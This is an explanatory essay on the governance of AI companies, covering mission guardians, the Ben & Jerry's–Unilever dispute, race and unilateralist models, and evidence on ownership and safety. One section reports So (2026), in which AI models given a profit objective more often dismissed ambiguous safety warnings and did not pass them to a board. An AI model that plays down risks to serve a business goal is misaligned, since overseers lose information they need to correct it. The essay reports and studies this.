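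The law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. According to a summary by Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, his *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) argued that a company with a serious social purpose must restrain its executives as well as its investors. Directors who are independent of both still need a reason to work for the social goal, which outside scrutiny or suitable rewards might provide.

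Tallarita also wanted boards to have more "cognitive distance" from AI developers, with directors who see the risks differently. The board that dismissed Altman included many AI experts, and he thought it might have had too little distance. His best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable. That could work for a data leak, but he concluded that governments would have to deal with catastrophic risks.

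### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Amoral drift would lead mission guardians to do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it has no reliable way to reward them for benefiting humanity. If investors can't remove them either, a bad decision may go uncorrected. Fried and Reiter's main evidence comes from the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's.

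Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and wanted it to serve both profits and people. They kept control after selling shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen to about half its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business. Unilever accepted a board on which nine of the eleven directors chose their own colleagues and successors to secure the deal. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

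For two decades the two sides kept their conflicts private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. They released flavours in support of progressive causes. They say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 to keep open a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, whose closure would have devastated the local economy.

The public conflict began over Israel, where Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the board to end those sales around 2014, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, focused increasingly on the issue. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate by location, so Zinger could not stop selling in the territories while still selling in Israel.

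In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors told NBC that this was not their position.

American senators attacked the decision, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger and some of Unilever's investors sued. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott and later joined the board. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, who had been about to lose his licence, by making him the permanent owner of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

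The directors sued Unilever for giving away part of the brand. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to buy from a Palestinian almond collective and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected Mittal's first two choices, and an arbitrator found this reasonable. Unilever then rejected the next two, and the directors sued again in 2024.

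Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent limited independent directors to nine years on the board, which forced out Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

### How much two failures can show

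Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could conflict sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count Altman's dismissal from OpenAI as a second failure, after Ben & Jerry's, because he returned and prominent safety researchers later left. They note that investors in those two companies had no power to remove the guardians, whereas a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can end its trust. They therefore expect any company that installs guardians in future to give investors a similar power.

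Both groups of guardians failed, but those at Ben & Jerry's had served for 21 years before the public conflict, and OpenAI's had served for more than four years after the company took in investors. That is two failures in about 26 years of service, or one every 13 years. If the risk is the same every year, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one failure every five years to one a century. Fried and Reiter also do not compare this rate with that of ordinary boards, which can also fail. Shareholders had elected the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing, whose failures of oversight hurt both the public and investors.

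The public record also over-represents failures, because a guardian who quietly persuades managers to hold back a dangerous product leaves little trace. We know about the Waterbury factory only because the directors mentioned it in a lawsuit years later.

Ben & Jerry's may not be as clear a failure as Fried and Reiter suggest. They write that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever also reported disappointing results within days of the announcement, as rising commodity prices squeezed its margins. The states' pension funds sold holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Gioino, which was less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Jope left after a failed attempt to buy a consumer-health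 business as well as the boycott. The boycott probably did damage Unilever, but nobody has separated its effects from those of the company's other troubles.

Whether the directors achieved the opposite of their mission depends on what they wanted. They failed badly if they wanted to end the sales, but came closer if they wanted Ben & Jerry's to have no part in them, because the business in Israel now belongs to Zinger, who has no rights to the English name. They also won a promise of money for Palestinian farmers. But they sued to stop the transfer, so they clearly did not regard it as a success.

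Fried and Reiter also argue that taking a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was never part of the company's "historical social mission" and broke a requirement in its articles to be nonpartisan. If so, the case is partly about directors who replaced the mission with their own cause. A more precise mission might reduce that danger at an AI company, although "benefit humanity" is less precise than the language in Ben & Jerry's articles. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is another reason to look for independent accounts.

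Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if its directors had not removed Altman. Harm to investors is not in itself a failure for the public, since guardians exist partly to impose such costs when safety requires it. Fried and Reiter accept this and say they do not know whether guardians whom investors can't remove are good for society.

The Ben & Jerry's case shows that guardians can make things worse by their own standards. The directors had the power to start the conflict but couldn't decide how it ended, because Unilever still controlled the business. AI guardians with limited powers could make the same mistake, for example by blocking a model and losing its developers to a less careful rival.

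Fried and Reiter have another doubt about guardians. They expect that if only one or two companies have guardians, other companies will "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that those guardians turn down. A guardian who agrees may decide that the mission itself requires the company to keep up with its competitors.

### Better us than them

People who think AI is dangerous sometimes build it because they think somebody less careful will otherwise build it first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

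A team scores 1 if it builds safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds safe AI, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e = 0, the team doesn't care which team builds safe AI, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected score is then about s − Δ.
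2. If the other team accepts defeat, its expected score is s × (1 − e).
3. Accepting defeat is at least as good when s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1, without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and better information about how the race stands can each increase the danger.

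A company that wants only profit has high enmity, because it earns nothing from a rival's success. A company that wants humanity to benefit should have less, since people benefit from safe AI whoever builds it. OpenAI's 2018 charter reflected this view. It promised that if a careful project came close to succeeding before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. But a company that believes only its own values are good enough to shape the future could have as much enmity as a profit-seeker, however sincere its mission.

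The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real companies release many AI systems, learn from each other's accidents and answer to governments. It is most useful for showing which beliefs make a race dangerous.

### How two careful developers can raise the risk

A developer can also join a race without any hostility towards its rival, because it thinks the rival is careless. Suppose it believes its own AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the developer is careful and 12% if it hurries, while its rival's AI has a 20% chance. It expects a 30% chance of finishing first if it is careful and 70% if it hurries.

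| Choice | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30% × 5% = 1.5% | 70% × 20% = 14% | 15.5% |
| Hurried | 70% × 12% = 8.4% | 30% × 20% = 6% | 14.4% |

Hurrying seems to lower the overall risk of disaster by 1.1 percentage points, even though it more than doubles the risk from the developer's own AI. A developer that cared only about preventing disaster would therefore hurry.

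Now suppose the rival has the same mission, makes the same estimates and reaches the same conclusion, and that the two developers are in fact equally careful. Because both hurry, the real risk is 12% whoever wins, instead of the 5% it would have been if neither had hurried. They also can't both have a 70% chance of winning. If each has an even chance and still believes its rival's risk is 20%, each would now put the total risk at 16%, which is worse than the 15.5% it was trying to avoid.

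Hurrying does reduce the danger if the rival's risk really is 20% and nothing will change it. But hurrying increases the danger if the rival's risk is below 17.25%, and no developer can measure a competitor's risk that accurately. People also tend to judge their own side generously. Moral licensing, the tendency to allow oneself worse conduct after doing something good, may make this worse in a company that is proud of its mission.

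A fine or a tax could persuade a developer that is hurrying for profit to slow down, but one that thinks it is preventing a disaster may accept the fine and keep hurrying. A developer with that mission may also find it easier to recruit people who would never have joined a race for profit.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions can fail even without a race. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one way in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several people could each do something alone that affects everyone, and their judgments vary, the person who acts will usually be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

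Developers might release a dangerous AI model even if none of them is greedy or careless. Suppose five developers could each release the model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run it. The release would do more harm than good, but each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases the weights is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%.

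Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to others' decisions not to act. If the five developers agreed to follow the majority, a harmful release would require three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of one would fall to less than 1%. AI developers read the same research and hire from each other, so their errors are probably not independent. An agreement would then help less, but the curse would also be weaker to begin with.

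The curse works in reverse when each person can stop something good. If any one of five guardians could veto a beneficial medical model, the most pessimistic of them would decide whether it was released. A veto over dangerous releases is therefore safest when a mistaken delay does little harm and the board can reverse it, and most harmful when lives depend on the product.

### Can a careful leader make others safer?

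Defenders of companies with a safety mission reply that a careful leader in the race can publish its methods, show that safeguards are affordable, and persuade governments to require them of everybody. The race model gives this some support, because a larger lead lets the leader choose more safety.

The reply supports careful leadership more than it supports hurrying to take the lead. Suppose the developer in the example could use its influence to reduce its rival's risk from 20% to 10%. If it hurried, the total risk by its own estimates would be 11.4% (70% × 12% plus 30% × 10%). If it had the same influence while staying careful, the total would be 8.5% (30% × 5% plus 70% × 10%). Hurrying makes sense only if a careful developer would have much less influence, which may be true if governments and rivals listen mainly to the leading companies.

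The reply would be stronger if rivals copied a safeguard that cost them money before any law required it, or if the leader gave up some of its lead to make its models safer. It would also be stronger if legislators adopted rules that the leader had proposed against its own commercial interest. That condition matters because a company may also favour rules that mainly burden smaller competitors. The reply would be much weaker if rivals sped up whenever the leader released a model.

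So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did so in 2023, though governments were also asking for them. The Harvard chapter traces the current race to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when a nonprofit board controlled the company. Fried and Reiter cite a news report that the board learned of the release only afterwards. They also note that competition led Anthropic to relax its safety policies in February 2026.

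## Experiments on decision-makers told to serve shareholders

Companies with a mission also differ from ordinary companies in their founders, staff and products, so their histories can't show how much the mission itself matters. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving all participants the same decision and changing only whom they are told to serve.

### A board with a dangerous drug

In 1969 American regulators planned to ban Panalba, an antibiotic made by the Upjohn Company. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, turned the case into a role-playing exercise for almost 2,000 students and managers from ten countries. Groups of seven played Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to choose among five options, ranging from recalling the drug immediately to fighting the ban in court and through politicians. They read in their briefing that Panalba caused an estimated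 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, that other companies' drugs worked as well at about the same price, and that bad publicity was very unlikely to hurt Upjohn's other products.

Some groups also received estimates of the losses, which Armstrong had invented to make the conflict clear. A recall would cost shareholders $20 million and customers nothing. Fighting the ban would cost shareholders $4 million, but customers would lose $33.8 million through uncompensated deaths and illnesses.

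| Board's stated duty | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose something in between | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Maximise shareholders' returns | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Consider all stakeholders, with figures for their losses | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| The same figures, with stakeholders' representatives on the board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

An explicit duty to shareholders made almost no difference, probably because most groups already assumed that a board should put shareholders first. A duty to all stakeholders did change decisions, but most of those groups chose a half-measure, such as selling the drug until the ban took effect. This duty changed decisions only when groups also saw figures on customers' losses. When Armstrong showed those figures to groups with no stated duty, they were no less likely to fight the ban.

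What people said beforehand poorly predicted what they did. Before the exercise, 76% of the participants Armstrong asked said that as managers they would serve all stakeholders. In a separate survey of 71 people, 97% called Upjohn's decision to fight the ban irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it themselves. In the actual case, Upjohn went to court and used political pressure, and it did not stop selling Panalba in the United States until 1970.

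The role descriptions may have pushed groups towards fighting the ban. Three of the seven members of the ordinary board started out in favour of the drug, and the president's notes suggested a friendly judge who might block the ban. The roles can't explain the drop from 76% to 23%, because the first stakeholder version used the same ones. A bigger limitation is that Panalba's victims were customers. The stakeholder instructions told directors not to serve "the common good or society in general", so the experiment is weak evidence of how boards treat people with no connection to the company.

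### The same people as directors and as partners

Most of Armstrong's participants were students. Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, recruited 34 serving directors of Fortune 200 companies, who had sat on an average of six boards. Rose randomly assigned half to answer as directors of a listed company and half as partners in a private firm.

In one case, a gap in the law let the firm cut down one of Oregon's last old-growth forests at a profit. One of the 17 directors voted to preserve the forest, compared with seven of the 17 partners. In the other case, the firm's factory released two equally dangerous toxins, but the law limited only one. Two directors voted to reduce the unregulated toxin even though this would reduce earnings, compared with 14 partners.

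The toxin result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The forest result is weaker than Rose reports. Rose gives the probability of so large a gap arising by chance as less than 0.1%, but a standard exact test gives about 4%.

In interviews afterwards, every participant recognised the ethical problem. Nearly all those who had answered as directors said their first duty was to shareholders, and many were upset by the decision they thought this required. They probably overestimated how much the law demanded of them, given how rarely courts overrule a board's honest business judgment. If ordinary directors wrongly believe that they are not allowed to protect the public, converting their company to a public benefit corporation could change their decisions even though it changes little about what a court would do.

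One director voted against profit in both cases. He said the earnings estimates were probably wrong because they left out the long-term effects of harming society. This kind of reasoning lets an ordinary board put safety first without breaking its duty. He was also the only participant with the title of Social Responsibility Officer, and he thought the post gave him some legal protection. A single person can't show that such posts work, but testing the idea on more directors would be cheap.

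Besides having different legal duties from directors, partners spend their own money and must cover the firm's losses. Rose argues that the law explains most of the gap, since nobody who answered as a partner mentioned legal liability. Some partners may also have wanted to look good, since 14 partners voted to reduce the toxin but only eight thought that most other partners would do the same.

A larger online experiment provides contrary evidence. In *Judging Corporate Directors by the Companies They Keep*, Tomlinson, Torrance and colleagues (2020) paid 400 people to play directors choosing between different mixes of benefits for shareholders, employees and the environment. A hundred read a summary of Delaware law, and the rest read a summary of a proposed American law that would require directors to balance these interests. Many players tried to balance the interests even when their instructions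 favoured one. But they chose between abstract bar charts, with no colleagues to persuade them and no career to protect, and they earned the same whatever they chose, so Rose's directors are better evidence of how experienced board members understand their job.

### When shareholders choose the manager

None of these participants could lose a job by displeasing shareholders. *Cui Bono, Benefit Corporation?* (Fischer, Goerg and Hamann, 2014) added that pressure in an experiment with 293 people in Bonn, nearly all of them students. One player was a company's shareholder, and another was a manager who divided €12.50 between the company and a real charity, which stood for the general public. They played ten rounds, and one round, picked at random, counted for real money.

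Some managers kept their job whatever they did. Others competed with two rivals, and the shareholder chose one of the three in each round. Half the managers in each group also read a passage from Germany's corporate governance code saying that managers run a company in the interest of its stakeholders, including the general public.

| Average share given to charity | Manager's job is safe | Managers compete for the job |
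|---|---|---|
| No stakeholder duty | 54% | 21% |
| Stakeholder duty | 39% | 17% |

Competition cut donations by more than half, and the stakeholder duty did not raise them. Among managers with safe jobs, those who read about the duty gave less, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the passage may have reminded managers of shareholders, because it names them first.

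Shareholders were less likely to rehire generous managers, so the managers were right to feel pressure. The instructions given to every manager stated that German law did not bind them to shareholders' wishes. More than half of those who competed for the job still said they felt bound, compared with about a tenth of those whose jobs were safe. In the last round, when there was no later round to be rehired for, half of the managers hired in the competitive versions gave everything to charity.

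This is a warning for public benefit corporations whose directors still need shareholders' votes, and it gives some support to the case for mission guardians. But a safe job doesn't guarantee good judgment. Players who owned the company gave away only 10% of the money, so managers with safe jobs were about four to five times as generous with other people's money as owners were with their own, which is the kind of behaviour Friedman objected to.

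Armstrong's stakeholder duty worked and the German one did not, perhaps because Armstrong's groups believed the whole board had adopted the duty and because they could see how much each option would harm customers. A company's stated mission may therefore have more effect if directors also regularly receive estimates of the harm their decisions could do to outsiders. No experiment has tested this with a real board.

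Real directors own shares, have reputations to protect, can ask lawyers for advice and know that real people may die. Money and the fear of dismissal could make them more protective of profit than these players were, while victims and journalists could make them more careful. The experiments are good evidence that a role or a duty can change a decision, but they don't show how large the change would be at an AI company, or whether other pressures would cancel it.

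### Does doing good excuse doing harm?

A mission could also make people less careful through moral licensing. For example, an engineer who feels virtuous for working at a safety-minded company might be more willing to skip a tedious test.

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, looked for this effect among more than 1,500 people they hired for a real job. Some of the workers learned that their employer gave money to charity. The number of workers who cheated the employer by neglecting their main task was 24% higher when the employer gave to charity.

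The effect may depend on the wording of the message. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018), Burbano and Chiles point out that the main results of an earlier version of the study were statistically significant only when the message described the donation as made "on behalf of all workers". That makes sense if licensing requires people to feel that they did the good deed themselves, but few companies describe their donations this way.

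Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in their own experiment. They hired online workers to make market research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who learned of their employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, about the same improvement as from signing an honour code. Learning of it did not stop them from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned. Workers who said they volunteered for charities misreported more, which fits moral licensing by individuals, though other differences between volunteers and non-volunteers may explain it.

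*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) found that messages about an employer's values made workers feel that they shared those values, but only if the employer didn't also threaten to monitor them. A company that relies on its mission to keep staff careful may therefore lose some of that benefit when it starts checking their work, though for dangerous technology the checks are probably still worth having.

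This evidence suggests that a mission may lead to moral licensing, but not predictably. The experiments all measured how short-term workers treated their employer, and no participant could endanger the public. A researcher who has chosen a company for its mission may respond quite differently from someone hired online for an hour.

### AI models with a profit objective

Companies now use AI models to review internal reports, and often include a business objective in the model's instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested what happens when that objective is profit. Eight models, each from a different developer, acted as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document with an ambiguous warning and decided whether to tell the board.

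- Workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but were still below the company's threshold for telling the board.
- Near-accidents were concentrated on one shift. The plant's safety manager thought this was because that shift was better at reporting them.
- A bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score was on the border between two categories, and the company's expert favoured the milder one.

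So's experiment tested three sets of instructions. The first contained no objective. The second made profitability the model's "primary objective", but warned it against raising routine matters and missing serious risks. The third added the costs of each mistake. None told the model to play down danger. The experiment ran every combination 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

The second set of instructions made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, down from 74.4% without an objective. The third set made models 5.4 points more likely to dismiss the risk, and they recommended telling the board in 66.0% of trials. The models also rated the same dangers as less severe when they had a profit objective.

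The models acknowledged the risks in more than 99% of their written reasoning, but they used financial arguments differently when given the profit objective. Without an objective, 56% of their reasoning included a financial case for telling the board, such as the cost of a lawsuit, and 24% included a financial argument for dismissing the risk. With the profit objective, these figures were 46% and 36%. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, but So measured the recommendations separately.

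Dismissing one of these warnings was not necessarily a mistake, because So deliberately chose cases on which competent reviewers could disagree. When the danger was obvious, every model reported it, whatever its instructions. The finding is therefore much less dramatic than Armstrong's, but it still matters because early signs of a serious problem are often ambiguous.

The effect also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's o4-mini became 20.7 points more likely to dismiss a risk, xAI's Grok 3 Mini more than 15 points and DeepSeek-R1 about 12. Models from ByteDance and Baidu responded mainly to the third set of instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed under either. The developer's motive does not explain this pattern, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with a mission, made the most susceptible model and one of the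 most resistant.

In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model used more reasoning effort. All eight models tested are now old, and eight is too few to predict how a new one would behave. The effect also narrowly missed significance in one of So's stricter statistical tests, which allows for differences between models. But when So tried four models in five other industries, the effect appeared in all five and averaged 12 points.

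### Balancing interests did not help much

The warning against raising routine matters might itself have made models less cautious, so a further 3,240 trials on four models omitted it and compared different objectives with no objective.

| Objective | Change in risk-dismissing judgments, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
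| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

According to So, the direction of the objective matters, because profit made models more permissive and safety did not. The "stakeholder aligned" result doesn't fit that conclusion well, since its effect was nearly as large as that of profit and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. The stakeholder result itself just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), so it could also be partly due to chance. If it is real, the cause may be business language in general more than profit in particular.

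The safety objective didn't make models more cautious either. They may already have prioritized safety when they had no objective, since the company policies in every version told them to report worrying safety trends to the board. In that case, almost any business objective weakened their existing caution, and adding safety to a profit objective did little to restore it.

This suggests that a public benefit corporation may not protect the public much better by copying its balanced mission into an AI assistant's instructions than by telling the assistant to maximise profit. The exact wording of the instructions could matter a lot, but So provides the materials for this part of the study only on request.

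Directors can act only on the dangers they hear about. At the rates in So's main experiment, a board that received 74 of every 100 borderline warnings would receive about 60 or 61 after someone added a sentence about profitability, even though nobody had decided to hide anything. A company can check for this by running old safety reports through its assistant with and without the business objective and comparing what reaches the board.

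## Safety under different owners in health care, energy and industry

An owner can influence an organisation for decades, far longer than the minutes or hours an experiment lasts. Researchers can study this longer influence in hospitals, nursing homes, power stations and factories, because thousands of them do much the same work for different kinds of owner. Nobody assigns owners at random, so each comparison may reflect something other than ownership, such as sicker patients or older equipment.

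### Hospitals and dialysis centres

*Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of research on ownership, reports a 2002 analysis by Devereaux and colleagues that combined 14 studies of adult patients in American hospitals. Patients in for-profit hospitals were 2% more likely to die than similar patients in private nonprofit ones. If 250 of 5,000 patients died in a nonprofit hospital, about 255 would die in a for-profit one. A separate study of 1.6 million patients in maternity care found a larger gap of 9.5% in deaths around birth.

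The main threat to this inference is that for-profit and nonprofit hospitals may treat different patients. Devereaux and colleagues thought this was more likely to hide part of the gap than to create it, because the nonprofits looked better once studies allowed for how ill the patients were. They also found that allowing for staffing reduced the gap in two of the studies, from 6% to 4% and from 3% to 1%, so some of the extra deaths probably occurred because for-profit hospitals employed fewer skilled staff.

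Newer research supports the point about staffing. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses in for-profit hospitals said that staffing was not at a safe level, compared with 54% in nonprofits, although the for-profit hospitals had much higher operating margins. The evidence on deaths is less consistent. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that 6.26% of heart-attack patients died during their first stay in for-profit hospitals and 6.53% in nonprofits. These are raw rates, so the for-profit hospitals may have treated milder cases. They also spent about $4,300 less on each first stay, but more of their patients returned within 30 days.

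Research on dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, shows that a small gap between for-profit and not-for-profit care can appear in one analysis but not in another. The overview reports a 9% higher risk of death in for-profit centres, based on eight studies. But *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* followed people who began treatment between 1998 and 2003 and found similar risks in both types of centre.

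*Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compared hospital admissions among 400,000 dialysis patients. After the usual adjustments for age, race, sex and time on dialysis, nonprofit centres had 4% fewer admissions. The gap disappeared once the researchers also adjusted for region, how long the owner had held the centre, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. That comparison left out patients who lacked these records, which may explain part of the change. Even so, an unrecorded factor could account for a 2% gap between hospitals.

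### Nursing homes

The evidence on nursing homes is broader. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003, mostly from the United States. In 40 of them, every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes, which in this review included publicly owned ones. In three, every significant difference favoured for-profit homes, and the rest had less consistent results.

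Comondore and colleagues pooled the results and found that nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff, which meant about 25 extra minutes of nursing per resident per day. Their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when someone lies still for too long. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and broke fewer regulations, but these two differences could be due to chance.

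Residents may differ between homes in ways the studies missed, and many studies relied on figures the homes reported themselves. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Comondore and colleagues tested whether the country, the date or the quality of each study's adjustments explained the variation, and none did. They concluded that nonprofit homes are better on average but warned that some for-profit homes provide excellent care.

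Deaths are harder to interpret than staffing. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes an Illinois study that found 3% fewer deaths in for-profit homes. But the study counted only deaths inside the homes, and the researchers thought for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, a newer Australian study, found that the risk of death was 13% higher in for-profit homes in cities and 17% higher in those in nearby regions. But residents of the two kinds of home had about the same number of emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Worse care would normally increase both emergencies and deaths, so differences between the residents may explain some of the gap in deaths.

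A study of private equity gives better evidence about cause and effect. Private equity funds buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) used records from 2000 to 2017 on about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of these homes. The sample included 4.2 million patients who came for short stays, usually after hospital treatment.

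Nursing homes took in healthier patients after private equity firms bought them, which would hide any harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients' houses and nursing homes. Most people choose a home nearby, so someone who lives close to a home owned by private equity is more likely to enter it, but the distance should have little to do with how ill that person is. Deaths during the stay or the next 90 days rose by 2% in a plain comparison and by 11% in the comparison based on distance. The 11% rise amounts to between one and two more deaths for every 100 patients.

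After a purchase, nursing assistants, who provide most of the everyday care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. But the homes also employed more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, and the sickest patients did not seem to be worse off.

The main doubt is that the funds chose which homes to buy. Gupta and colleagues compared each home before and after its purchase and found no sign that it was already getting worse, but their result may not apply to homes that no fund wanted. Every home in the sample was for-profit, so the study shows what happens when the incentive to make money becomes stronger but provides no direct evidence about nonprofits.

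### Earnings targets and shields from liability

Pressure for profit also varies within a company from one quarter to the next. Analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and a company's share price may fall if its earnings miss the forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched these forecasts with US government records of workplace injuries. Companies that barely met their forecast had more injuries than companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

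About one in 24 employees was injured at companies that just met or beat their earnings forecast, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to the researchers' article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017). The difference is about five more injuries per 1,000 workers. Heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending accompanied the higher injury rate.

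The main weakness in this inference is that a sudden rush of orders might both rescue a company's earnings and exhaust its workers, without any manager cutting corners. But the pattern of injuries suggests that incentives matter too. ISHN's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* reports that the link was weaker at companies with many government contracts and in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more. The researchers' own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), adds that managers may not realise that their efforts to raise output are causing injuries.

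Employees can see some of the dangers they face, unlike people who live near a toxic dump. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up pollution left by an insolvent subsidiary. The ruling changed the law in only some parts of the country, because courts elsewhere already protected parent companies. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses this difference to compare factories in the two areas, with a sample of 6,953 parent companies.

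Over the next five years, factories whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They did not produce more goods, but they cut measures to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment, by 15% to 17%. The increase in waste was concentrated in subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency, as the judgment-proof problem predicts. Another change in the affected areas at the same time could explain the increase only if it affected factories with the same parent company differently. This is good evidence that companies take less care when they expect to pay for less of the harm they cause, but it doesn't show how a company with a mission would have responded.

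*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared greenhouse-gas emissions from listed and private American companies between 2007 and 2016. Independent private companies were less likely than similar listed companies to pollute or to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. Private companies backed by investment funds were no different from listed ones. Owners choose whether to list a company, so the difference may arise because those who stay private were less eager to expand, or more attached to their neighbourhood, from the start.

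This result fits poorly with the theory in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, which, like Hart and Zingales' 2022 model, predicts that companies with many small shareholders will pollute less. Independent private companies polluted less even though they usually have a few large owners. Freedom from investors' short-term demands may have mattered more than the size of each owner's stake. If so, founders who control an AI company and want to protect the public could do so better than many small shareholders would.

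Listed companies may also pollute more because of how they pay managers. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and externalities*, observe that regulators cannot easily see many of the decisions that make a company money, such as how aggressively it markets opioids. In their model, owners who find it costly to monitor managers tie managers' pay to performance, which gives managers more reason to choose profitable activities that harm other people. Akey and Appel's data fit this idea, because pollution rose mainly at companies whose executives gained the most from risk-taking.

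### Nuclear reactors

When American states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had sold electricity at prices set by regulators, while the new owners sold it at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would ignore safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others, and found that safety improved and electricity generation rose after the sales.

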